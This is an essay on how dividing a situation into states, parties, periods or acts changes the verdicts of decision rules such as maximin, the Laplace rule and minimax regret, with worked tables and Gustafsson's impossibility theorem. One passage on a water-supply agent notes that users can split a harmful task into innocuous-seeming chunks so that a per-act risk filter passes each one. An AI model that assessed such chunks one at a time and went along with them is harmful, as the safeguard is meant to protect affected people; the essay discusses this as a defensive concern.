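# How dividing a situation into parties, outcomes and time periods changes what AI decision rules recommend

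## Three choice rules and the lists they work from

A choice rule is a procedure for ranking the options open to an agent, whether the agent is a person, a government office or a computer program acting on someone's behalf. To apply the rule, someone must first describe the situation, usually by listing the available acts, the ways the world might turn out, the people affected and the periods over which the effects fall. The same situation can be listed in many ways. A city can count its residents by district, by household or one at a time, and a forecaster can enter "rain" as a single possibility or enter "light rain" and "heavy rain" as two. Some rules give the same ranking whichever list the agent uses, but under others a different list can reverse the ranking. Mathematicians, economists and philosophers have studied these reversals since the 1950s, mostly with human choosers in mind.

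Researchers now also test AI systems as the chooser. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 20 language models assign batches of 50 tasks, one task at a time, to 12 smaller language models standing in for workers. Each task counted as welfare for the worker who received it, because it was an opportunity to work. Most of the 20 models sent the tasks to the most productive workers and distributed the work very unequally. The researchers scored fairness as one minus the Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality that equals 0 when every worker has the same number of tasks.

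That score depends on who counts as a recipient. Suppose an allocator gives eight tasks to each of 12 recipients, so the coefficient is 0. If the record-keeper then enters one recipient as two, with four tasks each, the coefficient rises to about 0.07, although nobody has gained or lost work.

### The decision table

Decision theorists usually set out a choice as a table. Each row is an act, and each column is a state, meaning a way the world might be that the agent does not control. Each cell holds the outcome of that act in that state and a number for how good the outcome is. The columns should form a partition, which is a division into parts that do not overlap and leave nothing out, so that exactly one state is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains that this layout separates belief from desire, since the agent is uncertain about states and cares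 about outcomes.

Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, uses the example of someone wondering whether to spend a year living on a boat in the Caribbean.

| | Boat seaworthy | Boat not seaworthy |
|---|---|---|
| Live on the boat | 200 | 20 |
| Stay at home | 100 | 100 |

The *expected value* of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. (Most of the literature says "expected utility".) For an act *a*, with *p(s)* for the probability of state *s* and *v(a, s)* for the value of the outcome:

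EV(*a*) = Σ *p(s)* × *v(a, s)*, summed over all states *s*.

If the boat has a 50% chance of being seaworthy, living on it has an expected value of 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110. Staying at home has an expected value of 100, so the expected-value rule favours the boat.

Maximin is the rule that picks the option whose worst item is best. Applied to states, it means choosing the act with the largest value of

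min *v(a, s)*, taken over all states *s*.

The worst outcome on the boat is worth 20 and the worst at home is worth 100, so maximin recommends staying home. The rule doesn't require probabilities, which is much of its appeal when nobody can supply them.

Splitting a state into two columns doesn't change an option's expected value as long as the state's probability is divided between them. For example, if "seaworthy" becomes "seaworthy, mild winter at home" at 30% and "seaworthy, hard winter at home" at 20%, and all the values stay the same, the boat's expected value is still 60 + 40 + 10 = 110. But if the agent has no probabilities and weights every column equally, the split can change the result, because each column's weight depends on the number of columns.

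### People and periods as columns

The philosopher John Broome's *Weighing Goods* (1991), as the Oxford Uehiro Centre summarizes it, treats good as located in three dimensions: time, people and states of nature. So instead of a column for each state, a table can have one for each affected party or each year of a plan. A party is whatever the rule counts as one unit, such as a person, a household or a district.

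The arithmetic is so similar in the two settings that economists have moved proofs from one to the other. In *Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*, Maskin (1979) proved results about choice without probabilities by treating each state of nature as an individual and each decision as an option for society, then applying a theorem about social choice.

Maximin over people is a different principle from maximin over states, because someone can care most about the worst-off person and still be quite willing to gamble. The best-known principle related to maximin over people is the philosopher John Rawls's difference principle, under which social and economic inequalities must bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged members of society. According to the encyclopedia entry *Maximin Principle*, Rawls rejected the name "maximin" for his principle because readers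 tended to confuse it with the rule for choosing under uncertainty.

### Rights as a filter on acts

A *rights-based rule* forbids acts that violate someone's right, whatever good they would do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) contrasts such views with a "utilitarianism of rights", on which an agent should minimize violations, even if that means committing one. A rights-based rule forbids a violation even when it would prevent several others of the same kind, which is why the philosopher Robert Nozick called rights "side-constraints". Pomona College's *Nozick on Rights* gives the example of a sheriff who can save ten innocent people from a riot by executing one innocent person. The execution seems right if the sheriff only counts lives, but a side-constraint forbids it.

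Some deployed AI systems have constraints with this structure. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company's Claude models should behave, lists seven things that Claude should never do, including giving serious help to people who want to build weapons that could cause mass casualties. Anthropic describes these constraints as "boundaries or filters on the space of acceptable actions". They limit Claude's own actions and don't require it to stop others from doing the same things. Refusing, the null action, always satisfies all of them.

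A filter also needs a way to handle acts that only might violate a right. Anthropic intends its constraints mainly for cases where the model knows that an act falls in a forbidden category or thinks it "quite likely". A numerical version sets a *risk threshold* and forbids any act whose probability of violating a right is above it. Philosophers' "threshold constraints" are different. Rawling, in *Deontology*, describes them as prohibitions that hold only up to a certain threshold, which usually concerns how much harm the forbidden act would avert.

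Expected value and maximin depend on the lists of states, parties and periods. A risk-threshold rule depends instead on the list of acts, because it compares a probability with the threshold once for each act.

### A city's water, divided two ways

In an invented city, a software agent must choose between two plans for the water supply. The city has two districts, North and South, with 100 residents each. The numbers give the average quality of service per person. The outcome of each plan is certain, so there is only one state, and the columns represent parties.

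| | North (100 people) | South (100 people) | Worst district | Sum, one weight per district | Total over all residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 6 | 6 | **6** | 12 | 1,200 |
| Plan B | 7.5 | 5 | 5 | **12.5** | **1,250** |

Maximin over districts selects plan A, because A's worst district has 6 and B's has 5. Adding up the district figures selects B, and so does adding up over residents, which multiplies each district's figure by its population.

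The agent then receives separate figures for two neighbourhoods of South, each with 50 residents. Plan A would serve South-west badly and South-east very well, while Plan B would serve both equally.

| | North (100) | South-west (50) | South-east (50) | Worst party | Sum, one weight per party | Total over all residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 6 | 2 | 10 | 2 | **18** | 1,200 |
| Plan B | 7.5 | 5 | 5 | **5** | 17.5 | **1,250** |

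The pipes and pumps are the same in both tables, but maximin now recommends plan B instead of A, and the sum with one weight per party now recommends A instead of B. Only the total over residents recommends the same plan as before.

Every household with a valid account also has a right to water. Plan A requires the agent to close two valves, and each closure has an independent 4% chance of wrongly cutting off an entitled household. Plan B requires no closures. The agent works under a 5% risk threshold. If it checks each closure separately, both pass at 4%. If it checks plan A as a single act, the chance of at least one wrongful cut-off is 1 − 0.96 × 0.96 = 7.84%, and the plan fails. Whether the filter permits the two closures therefore depends on whether the agent counts them as one act or two.

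Users can exploit this kind of gap. Anthropic warns of people who "split a harmful task in more innocuous-seeming chunks" and suggests that Claude think about its responses as broad policies, not only one at a time.

### Duplicates, hidden differences and moved boundaries

Splitting South raised the number of parties from two to three and revealed a difference that the average had hidden. To find out which of these changed each verdict, we can look at splits that do only one of them.

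A *duplicating split* gives every new part the same values as the whole. If South had been uniform, with both neighbourhoods at 6 under plan A and at 5 under plan B, maximin would still have chosen A, because repeating a number doesn't change the minimum. The sum with one weight per party would have been 6 + 6 + 6 = 18 for plan A and 7.5 + 5 + 5 = 17.5 for plan B. These are the same totals as in the second table, so the inequality within South contributed nothing to that reversal. If the agent divides South into *k* equal parts and leaves North whole, the sums are 6 + 6*k* for plan A and 7.5 + 5*k* for plan B. Plan A leads whenever *k* exceeds 1.5, so whoever draws up the list can determine the result by choosing *k*.

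A rule has *split invariance* if duplicating splits never change its ranking. Maximin and the total over residents have it, but the sum with one weight per party does not.

A *revealing split* has parts that differ from one another, and maximin is sensitive to such splits. A district's figure is an average, so at least one of its parts must lie at or below it. Splitting can therefore lower an option's worst value but never raise it. Plan A's worst value fell from 6 to 2 while plan B's stayed at 5, so maximin switched from A to B. If a further split by household showed ten people in North receiving only 1 under plan B, and nobody receiving less than 2 under plan A, maximin would switch back to A.

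The city can also keep two districts and move the line between them, which splits and merges districts at once. If everyone in North receives the same service and the new line runs from north to south, West consists of half of North plus South-west, and East consists of the other half plus South-east. Plan A then averages 4 in West and 8 in East, while plan B averages 6.25 in both, so maximin selects B even though the number of districts has not changed. The sums remain 12 for A and 12.5 for B because the new districts are again equal in population. The sums can change when the populations are unequal. If South-east forms one district and the other 150 residents form the second, plan A scores 10 + 4.67 = 14.67 and plan B scores 5 + 6.67 = 11.67.

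### When a changed verdict is a fault

Gustafsson (2022) objects in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature* that a ranking is arbitrary if it depends on an arbitrary division of the states. The same holds for parties and acts. A change in verdict is a fault when nothing relevant to the choice has changed, but it is appropriate when the new list contains a relevant fact that the old one lacked.

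By that standard, maximin's move to plan B was proper. The agent learned that 50 people would get a service of 2, and a rule meant to protect the worst-off ought to respond to that. The sum's reversal is a fault, even though the same information accompanied it, because it would have happened even if service were uniform across the South. This suggests that a way to test other cases is to replace each new part's figures with the average of the whole it came from and apply the rule again. If the recommendation still changes, the number of items caused the change.

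The sum's sensitivity to how the city is divided into districts can be defended in some cases. Suppose the city's charter gives every district council an equal claim on the water service, much as some federations give each member state an equal vote. Then a district is a party in its own right, and founding a new one changes who has a claim. The rule's sensitivity would be justified, and any complaint should go to whoever drew the boundaries. Without such a charter, districts get equal weight only because of how the records happen to be kept. The valve closures are open to a similar argument. Listing them separately reveals no new risk, so the changed verdict looks like a fault unless there is an independent reason to regard them as two acts.

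Philosophers disagree about which differences between outcomes are relevant. Thoma shows why agents cannot decide this however they like. Someone who prefers *b* to *a*, *c* to *b* and *a* to *c* has circular preferences, which standard theories of rational choice forbid. But if the person treats "*a* when compared with *b*" and "*a* when compared with *c*" as different outcomes, the preferences are no longer circular. If every such distinction is allowed, the ban on circular preferences rules nothing out. Broome would treat two outcomes as distinct only if it would not be irrational to prefer one to the other. The philosopher Philip Pettit asks instead whether they differ in some quality that the agent cares about.

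Gustafsson considers a related principle that separates two states only if some possible act would have different outcomes in them. He concedes that it would probably make the number of states increase enormously. He also proves that, when probabilities are missing, no rule can satisfy both split invariance and four other attractive conditions.

Even with an agreed standard of relevance, nobody can list everything relevant. Savage, the statistician whose 1954 theory made the decision table standard, called a problem that specifies every relevant eventuality a "grand world". According to Thoma, the philosopher James Joyce accepts that real agents work with coarser "small worlds", and holds that this is rational to the extent that they have good reason to expect the full problem to give the same answer. District averages are enough for the water agent to meet that condition for one of its rules,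 because an average multiplied by a population gives the district's exact total. The 1,200 and 1,250 would not change under any finer survey that confirmed the averages. But an average does not determine the minimum, so an agent that applies maximin on behalf of individual residents needs to know how service varies inside each district before it can trust its answer.

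## Splitting states when probabilities are unknown

An agent decides *under ignorance* when it can list the possible states but has no probabilities for them. Planners of long-lived infrastructure often see themselves in this position. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022) uses the example of home heating in Britain. Households may switch to hydrogen or to electric heat pumps, depending on government action, technology and public attitudes, and there seems to be no reasonable way to assign probabilities to the scenarios for 2040.

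Some choices are easy even so. One act *dominates* another if it is at least as good in every state and better in at least one, and an agent can drop a dominated act without knowing how likely anything is. For the choices that remain, the oldest method is the *Laplace rule*, which gives every listed state the same probability and then maximizes expected value. Maximin ranks acts by their worst outcomes. *Hurwicz's rule*, which the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed in 1951, scores each act by a weighted average of its worst and best outcomes:

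H(*a*) = α × (worst outcome of *a*) + (1 − α) × (best outcome of *a*).

The agent chooses how pessimistic to be by setting α, a number from 0 to 1. When α = 1, the rule is the same as maximin.

*Minimax regret*, which Savage published in the same year, compares acts with one another. An act's regret in a state is the gap between its value and that of the best available act in that state. The rule picks the act whose largest regret is smallest. Anderson and Zachary explain its appeal with a disaster scenario in which every plan does terribly. Maximin would choose whichever plan is slightly less terrible in the disaster, even if that plan gave up large benefits in most other scenarios. Minimax regret avoids this because the plans are about equally bad in the disaster, so their regrets there are small.

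The rules often disagree. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (Denœux, 2018) considers an investor who distinguishes three economic scenarios and must buy one of four stocks. The best score under each rule is in bold.

| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Worst outcome | Hurwicz score (α = 0.5) | Average | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock 1 | 37 | 25 | 23 | **23** | 30 | 28.3 | 71 |
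| Stock 2 | 49 | 70 | 2 | 2 | 36 | 40.3 | **26** |
| Stock 3 | 4 | 96 | 1 | 1 | 48.5 | 33.7 | 45 |
| Stock 4 | 22 | 76 | 25 | 22 | **49** | **41** | 27 |

Maximin selects stock 1, minimax regret selects stock 2, and the Laplace and Hurwicz rules select stock 4. Since the rules can't all be right, theorists have looked for general conditions that a good rule should meet. Split invariance was among the earliest conditions proposed.

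### One state becomes two

The Laplace rule fails that condition. Gustafsson gives a small example with two options, *o1* and *o2*.

| | S1 | S2 |
|---|---|---|
| *o1* | 8 | 2 |
| *o2* | 1 | 7 |

With a probability of 1/2 for each state, *o1* has an expected value of 4 + 1 = 5 and *o2* has 0.5 + 3.5 = 4, so the Laplace rule ranks *o1* higher. Splitting S2 into two duplicates, S2′ and S2″, gives each of the three states a probability of 1/3. The expected value of *o1* becomes (8 + 2 + 2)/3 = 4 and that of *o2* becomes (1 + 7 + 7)/3 = 5, which reverses the ranking.

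The split lowered the probability of S1 from 1/2 to 1/3 without any evidence against S1. With *k* copies of S2, the probability of S1 would be 1/(*k* + 1). The other three rules select *o1* on both lists. Its worst outcome is 2, compared with 1 for the other option, its largest regret is 5, compared with 7, and its Hurwicz score is one point higher for every value of α.

Denœux produces the same fault in the stock table by splitting scenario 1 according to whether there is life on Mars. No payoff changes, but the first column now counts twice. Stock 2's average rises to 42.5 and stock 4's falls to 36.25, so the Laplace rule switches to stock 2. If the investor then learns that there is no life on Mars, one of the duplicate columns disappears and the rule switches back to stock 4.

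The economist Ken Binmore considers this sensitivity fatal. According to Gustafsson, Binmore objects that a completely ignorant agent has no reason to accept that the duplicates of a state are separate and equally probable states.

### Why only the best and worst outcomes remain

The mathematician John Milnor had stated Binmore's requirement as an axiom decades earlier. Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, compared rules for decisions under ignorance by the axioms they satisfy. Most later authors cite the 1954 version. His axiom of *column duplication* applies split invariance to decision tables by requiring that adding a column identical to an existing one not change the ranking of the acts. Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, explain that under this axiom, describing the states in more detail should not change preferences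 if it changes no outcomes. Maskin thought the axiom captured the idea of complete ignorance better than any other property he examined.

Arrow and Hurwicz (1977), in *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance*, a paper that first appeared in 1972, wanted a criterion that did not presuppose a fixed list of states at all. They combined column duplication with three other conditions:

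- Relabelling the states or the acts makes no difference.
- If some acts drop out of the menu and at least one of the best acts remains, the best acts of the smaller menu are those that were best before.
- An act that is at least as good in every state as one of the best acts is itself one of the best.

They proved that any rule that meets all four conditions can depend only on each act's best and worst outcomes. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew gives a short version of the argument in *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020). He uses letters for the payoffs, but numbers make the steps easier to follow. We can write an act as a list of its values in each state.

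1. With two states, (0, 100) and (100, 0) are equally good, because they differ only in the labels of the states.
2. Split the second state. By column duplication, (0, 100, 100) and (100, 0, 0) are still equally good.
3. By relabelling, (100, 0, 0) is as good as (0, 0, 100).
4. So (0, 0, 100) is as good as (0, 100, 100).
5. The act (0, 50, 100) is at least as good as the first of these in every state and never better than the second, so it must be equal to both.

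The middle outcome, 50, could be any other number between 0 and 100 without making a difference. According to *Dynamic consistency and decision making under vacuous belief* (2012), the conclusion also holds under weaker assumptions, even if acts are only sets of consequences with no underlying states.

This is a serious drawback of split invariance. Suppose one act yields 100 in ninety-nine states and 0 in the hundredth, while another yields 0 in ninety-nine states and 100 in the hundredth. A rule that meets the four conditions has to treat them as equally good. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives a more vivid example against maximin in *Gustafsson on decision-making under ignorance* (2023). Two people find a discarded plastic bag in a park. One offers the other a million pounds, unless the bag contains a red tetrahedron inscribed with "R.H.S." in green ink, in which case the other person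 owes a penny. Maximin recommends refusing, because the worst result of accepting is losing a penny.

Hurwicz's rule accepts that offer unless α is almost exactly 1, but it goes wrong when the stakes are reversed. If the offer pays £1 million when the bag contains the tetrahedron and costs £1,000 otherwise, then with α = 0.5 and values in pounds, accepting scores 499,500 and refusing scores 0, so the rule accepts.

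Rules of this kind also depend heavily on which extreme scenarios are on the list, even though duplicates don't affect them. Anderson and Zachary studied planners who choose *n* continuous quantities, such as the capacities of several power plants. They found that at most *n* + 1 scenarios determine the solution under minimax cost or minimax regret. If a planner sets two quantities and considers fifty scenarios, at most three of those scenarios determine the answer. They conclude that in many cases the method replaces arbitrary probabilities with "a similarly arbitrary choice of a very small number of specific scenarios".

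### Gustafsson's impossibility theorem

One might hope for a better rule that keeps split invariance and still takes account of the middle outcomes. Gustafsson shows that such a rule would have to give up something else. His theorem concerns five conditions, and no rule can satisfy them all:

- *Split invariance*: the ranking of two options does not change when a state is split into duplicates.
- *Pairwise state symmetry*: if only two options are available, and one is just like the other except that two states have exchanged payoffs, the options are equally good. This applies only if the agent considers neither state more probable than the other.
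- *Expansion consistency*, which Milnor called "row adjunction": adding another option does not change how two options compare.
- *Strong dominance*: an option that is at least as good as another in every state, and better in some state, is preferred.
- *Transitivity*: if *x* is at least as good as *y*, and *y* is at least as good as *z*, then *x* is at least as good as *z*.

The proof uses four choice situations, which Gustafsson numbers Three to Six. Situation Five contains all the options and states that the proof needs.

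| | S1 | S2′ | S2″ | Situations in which the option is available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *o1* | 2 | 1 | 1 | Three, Four and Five |
| *o2* | 1 | 2 | 2 | All four |
| *o3* | 2 | 2 | 1 | Five and Six |

1. In Situation Three there are only two states, S1 and S2, and two options, *o1* = (2, 1) and *o2* = (1, 2). Each is the other with the payoffs exchanged, so by symmetry they are equally good.
2. Situation Four splits S2 into S2′ and S2″, which gives *o1* = (2, 1, 1) and *o2* = (1, 2, 2). By split invariance they are still equally good.
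3. Situation Five adds *o3* = (2, 2, 1). By expansion consistency, *o1* and *o2* remain equally good.
4. Situation Six contains only *o2* and *o3*. Exchanging the payoffs of S1 and S2″ turns one into the other, so by symmetry they are equally good.
5. By expansion consistency, *o2* and *o3* are also equally good in Situation Five, where *o1* is available too.
6. By transitivity, *o1* and *o3* are equally good in Situation Five. But *o3* pays more than *o1* in S2′ and the same in the other two states, so by strong dominance *o3* is better, which is a contradiction.

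Every rule must therefore break at least one condition. Applying the rules to Situation Five shows where each one does so.

| Rule | Ranking in Situation Five | Condition given up |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace | *o2* and *o3* tie, ahead of *o1* | Split invariance |
| Maximin | All three tie | Strong dominance |
| Hurwicz | All three tie | Strong dominance |
| Minimax regret | All three tie | Strong dominance, and in other cases expansion consistency |
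| Leximin | *o2* and *o3* tie, ahead of *o1* | Split invariance |
| Maximin, ignoring states in which the two options agree | *o1* ties with *o2* and *o2* with *o3*, but *o3* beats *o1* | Transitivity |

*Leximin* is maximin with ties broken by the second-worst outcome, then by the third-worst, and so on. Unlike maximin, it satisfies strong dominance, but it violates split invariance. In Situation Three, both options have a worst outcome of 1 and a second-worst of 2, so they tie. After S2 is split into two states, the outcomes from worst to best are 1, 1, 2 for *o1* and 1, 2, 2 for *o2*. Leximin now prefers *o2* because its second-worst outcome is better.

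Splitting a state can also reverse a strict preference under leximin. The options (2, 1) and (1, 3) have equal worst outcomes, and their second-worst outcomes are 2 and 3, so leximin prefers the second option. If the first state is doubled, the options become (2, 2, 1) and (1, 1, 3). Their second-worst outcomes are now 2 and 1, so leximin prefers the first. Maskin's comparison of the rules shows that leximin satisfies a weaker form of column duplication, limited to cases in which no two acts ever have outcomes of equal value. In those cases the worst outcomes already differ, so leximin never reaches the tie-break, where the number of duplicates matters.

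The modified maximin rule in the last row compares two options only in the states where they differ. It satisfies strong dominance and split invariance, but its rankings can form a cycle. Gustafsson notes that the protective criterion, a published rule related to maximin, also violates transitivity.

### Half a state against a whole one

The fourth step of the proof is the most likely to raise doubts, because it exchanges the payoffs of S1, a whole state, with those of S2″, which is half of S2. The agent knows nothing about how S1 compares with either S2 or S2″, so it has no grounds for giving S2″ less weight than S1. If it gives S1 more weight because S1 has not been split, it is treating its own way of listing the states as evidence. Someone who had started from the three-state list would not have thought to weight S1 more heavily for that reason.

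Norton (2008) argues in *Ignorance and Indifference* that a completely ignorant agent has the same degree of belief in every outcome that might or might not occur and in each of its parts. He uses an example from the economist John Maynard Keynes, in which a man comes from France, Ireland or Great Britain. If the agent assigns equal probabilities to the three countries, France gets 1/3, but if Ireland and Great Britain are merged into "British Isles", France gets 1/2. Norton thinks the agent is right to be indifferent in both cases and that the mistake is to express ignorance as a probability.

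Norton finds far-fetched the common reply that an agent should be indifferent over only one of the lists. He strengthens his case with an example in which two descriptions mirror each other exactly, so neither has a better claim to be the right one. A glass contains water and wine, and the ratio of water to wine is between 1/2 and 2. If the agent spreads probability evenly over that ratio, the chance that the glass contains more wine than water is 1/3, but if the agent uses the ratio of wine to water instead, the chance is 2/3.

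Symmetry requires the agent to act as if two states were equally probable, which might also seem to build the Laplace rule into the proof. Gustafsson replies that maximin, minimax regret and Hurwicz's rule all satisfy the condition. Acting as if the states were equally likely in Situations Three and Six doesn't commit an agent to doing so in every other decision. This reply seems right, and the proof supports it. If S1 were as probable as S2 and also as probable as S2″, the probability of S2′ would have to be zero. An agent with ordinary probabilities who gives S2′ a positive probability therefore can't accept both uses of symmetry, so the theorem isn't a problem for such an agent. Schwarz similarly calls the condition "obviously absurd" for anyone who has probabilities and plausible for anyone who has none.

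An agent could try to block the proof by saying that *o1* and *o2* are incomparable instead of equally good. Incomparability, unlike equality, is not transitive, so the transitivity step would fail. Gustafsson answers that there is no reason to consider the options incomparable here, because for each advantage of one, the other has an exactly matching advantage.

The proof assumes that the situations could arise, but sometimes they could not. A firm may know that its worst possible result in a boom is better than its best possible result in a recession, so no option's boom and recession payoffs could be swapped. Puppe and Schlag show that if the possible payoffs in the two states never overlap, a rule that ignores the recession satisfies all the axioms that Milnor used to single out maximin. If one act pays 0 in the recession and 20 in the boom, and another pays 1 and 10, that rule selects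 the first act, while maximin selects the second to gain one unit in the recession.

### Doing without strong dominance

Maximin and Hurwicz's rule avoid the contradiction by treating *o1* and *o3* as equally good. This is hard to justify, because *o3* is never worse than *o1* and might be better. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) describes respect for dominance as a consensus among decision theorists. However, Schwarz cites the philosopher Lara Buchak, who has argued that risk-averse agents need not follow strong dominance. But since *o3* is never worse, it is unclear what a cautious agent would be guarding against.

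In practice an agent can discard the dominated options first and then apply maximin to the rest, as Denœux does. This agent never chooses *o1* when *o3* is available. When only *o1* and *o2* are available, it regards both as best, but once *o3* is added, it regards only *o2* and *o3* as best. Adding *o3* changes how *o1* and *o2* compare, so the agent violates expansion consistency instead.

Minimax regret has the same weakness in a more serious form. Duplicating a state doesn't change its choice, but adding an act can. Suppose the investor hears of another stock that pays 0, 100 and 0 in the three scenarios. It raises the best available payoff in scenario 2 from 96 to 100, so stock 2's largest regret rises from 26 to 30. Stock 4's stays at 27, so the rule switches from stock 2 to stock 4. The new stock itself isn't chosen, because its largest regret is 49. Anderson and Zachary warn that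 this leaves public planning open to manipulation when firms propose the projects, because a project that nobody selects can change which of the others wins.

Some philosophers reject expansion consistency. Schwarz mentions Amartya Sen's argument that polite people may violate it. For example, a guest might leave the last biscuit on a plate but take one if there were two. Schwarz replies that the theorem doesn't depend on what the agent values. It also applies to an agent who cares only about its own immediate pleasure, and that agent couldn't justify a violation by appealing to manners.

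A defender of maximin could fall back on *weak dominance*, the principle that an option is preferred if it is better in every state. Maximin satisfies this principle, and Gustafsson's proof doesn't contradict it. But the contradiction returns if we add another of Milnor's axioms, *column linearity*, which requires the ranking to stay the same if every act gains or loses the same amount in one state. By step 6, (2, 1, 1) is equal to (2, 2, 1). Lowering both by 1 in the first state makes (1, 1, 1) equal to (1, 2, 1), so raising one payoff from 1 to 2 doesn't change the ranking. We can raise the other two payoffs in the same way by relabelling the states and applying column linearity again. This makes (1, 1, 1) equal to (2, 2, 2), which contradicts weak dominance because the second is better in every state.

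This impossibility follows from Milnor's own results. As Maskin reports them, the Laplace rule is the only rule that satisfies column linearity, symmetry and weak dominance and ranks any two options the same way regardless of which other options are available. The Laplace rule violates column duplication.

How much this should worry a defender of maximin depends on whether they accept column linearity. Puppe and Schlag think the axiom has little intuitive appeal, but Anderson and Zachary's heating example gives a reason to want it. If a country converts its homes to hydrogen, it must pay for the pipes whichever power stations it builds. A planner who minimizes the worst cost could therefore choose power stations based on the price of pipes. Minimax regret subtracts such shared costs, but how it ranks two options can depend on which other options are available.

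### Giving up split invariance

If the other four conditions are worth keeping, split invariance must be rejected, as Gustafsson and Pettigrew both conclude. That leaves rules that depend on the list of states. Gustafsson considers whether the Laplace rule could avoid this dependence by giving equal probabilities to an option's distinct outcomes instead of to the states. In Situation Five, *o1* and *o3* each have two distinct outcomes, 1 and 2, so both would score 1.5, which again violates strong dominance.

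Pettigrew (2020), in *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion*, starts from what Hurwicz's rule leaves out. If two acts have the same best and worst outcomes but one has a better middle outcome, the rule can't prefer it. Pettigrew therefore gives a weight to every position in the order from worst to best:

H(*a*) = α₁ × (worst) + α₂ × (second-worst) + … + αₙ × (best), with weights that add up to 1.

Equal weights produce the Laplace rule, and putting all the weight on the worst outcome produces maximin. Denœux reviews the same family as "ordered weighted averages". If every weight is above zero, the rule satisfies strong dominance. But a split adds a position to the order, so the agent needs new weights, and the ranking of the options can change. In Gustafsson's first example, suppose the agent uses weights of 0.6 and 0.4 for two states, so that *o1* scores 4.4 and *o2* scores 3.4. With weights of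 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 after the split, *o1* scores 3.2 and *o2* scores 4.

The Laplace rule at least has an independent argument in its favour. Sinn (1980), in *A Rehabilitation of the Principle of Insufficient Reason*, starts from an agent who has no idea which of two states is more likely. The agent must regard (8, 2) and (2, 8) as equally good, since a preference would show that it thought one state more plausible. Suppose a fair coin decides which of the two the agent receives. The *independence axiom* of expected utility theory implies that replacing one prize in a lottery with an equally good prize doesn't change the lottery's value, so the coin toss is worth as much as (8, 2). Whichever state is true, the coin toss pays 8 or 2, each with a known probability of one half. The agent must therefore value (8, 2) as if each state had a known probability of one half.

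This shows what to do with a given list, and Sinn accepts that different lists lead to different probabilities. His example is the eighteenth-century mathematician D'Alembert, who divided two tosses of a coin into three cases: heads, tails then heads, and tails then tails. Sinn argues that D'Alembert was right to give each case a probability of 1/3 if he saw no reason to favour any of them, although a tree diagram of the tosses would have led him to 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4.

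When an agent can't decide between two lists of possible outcomes, Sinn recommends giving each list equal weight. In Savage's example, someone draws two balls from an urn, and each ball is white or black. If the outcomes on a list are treated as equally likely, the chance of drawing one ball of each colour is 1/3 when the agent lists three combinations and 1/2 when it also distinguishes the order. Sinn's method averages these to 5/12. But the result still depends on which lists the agent considers. Adding the list "same colour" and "different colours", which gives 1/2, changes the average to 4/9.

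Schwarz concludes that there is no good way to decide without probabilities. He also thinks an agent can probably always assign them, at least vaguely. He concedes that Gustafsson's theorem doesn't prove that every rule for ignorance is bad, because giving up split invariance may not always be terrible. He suggests that a Laplace rule might even work well if the agent applied it to states between which its evidence was neutral. But such a rule would first determine what the agent should believe, so it would no longer be a rule for deciding under ignorance.

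An agent whose probabilities come from evidence avoids Gustafsson's reversal, because splitting S2 only divides that state's probability between the duplicates.

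## Dividing outcomes when probabilities are known

The protection comes from the way probabilities add. In expected utility theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) sets it out, the probability that one or other of two incompatible events happens is the sum of their probabilities. Suppose an act has value *v* in a state with probability *p*, and the agent splits the state into parts with probabilities *p₁* to *pₖ* that add up to *p*. The proof that expected value survives the split takes two lines:

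1. If every part has the value *v*, the parts contribute *p₁v* + … + *pₖv* = (*p₁* + … + *pₖ*)*v* = *pv*, which is what the whole contributed.
2. If the parts have different values *v₁* to *vₖ*, the right value for the whole is their average weighted by probability, *v* = (*p₁v₁* + … + *pₖvₖ*)/*p*, so the parts again contribute *pv*.

The boat in the Caribbean was worth 200 if seaworthy, with a probability of 50%. Suppose the 200 is the average of a calm season worth 240, with a probability of 30%, and a rough season worth 140, with a probability of 20%. Listed separately, the two seasons contribute 72 + 28 = 100 to the expected value, the same as 0.5 × 200. Expected value is therefore unchanged by revealing splits as well as duplicating ones, whereas a revealing split can change what maximin recommends.

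The proof assumes that the agent's probabilities stay the same when the list changes, which is often untrue of people and language models. It also assumes that each state has the same probability whichever act the agent chooses, that each outcome's assigned value is correct, and that the agent counts every part, however improbable.

### States that depend on the act

Suppose the water agent must decide whether to service an old pump before winter. Servicing costs 10 units of value.

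| | Pump survives | Pump fails |
|---|---|---|
| Service the pump | 90 | 0 |
| Skip the service | 100 | 10 |

Skipping the service is better by 10 in both columns, so it dominates. But servicing the pump cuts its chance of failing from 50% to 5%. The dominance argument is misleading because it compares the acts column by column and so ignores this reduction, which is the main effect of servicing.

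Savage's formula is the one introduced with the decision table. It has a single probability for each state, *p(s)*, so skipping comes out 10 ahead whatever the agent takes the chance of failure to be. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replaced *p(s)* with *p(s | a)*, the probability of the state given that the agent performs the act:

Des(*a*) = Σ *p(s | a)* × *v(a, s)*, summed over all states *s*.

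"Des" stands for desirability. Servicing scores 0.95 × 90 + 0.05 × 0 = 85.5, and skipping scores 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 10 = 55.

Savage's formula can reach the same answer, but anyone who applies it must first find states whose probabilities don't depend on the act (Bradley and Stefánsson 2015, *Counterfactual Desirability*). Here the states could describe what the pump would do under each act.

| | Survives either way (50%) | Survives only if serviced (45%) | Fails either way (5%) | Expected value |
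|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service the pump | 90 | 90 | 0 | **85.5** |
| Skip the service | 100 | 10 | 10 | 55 |

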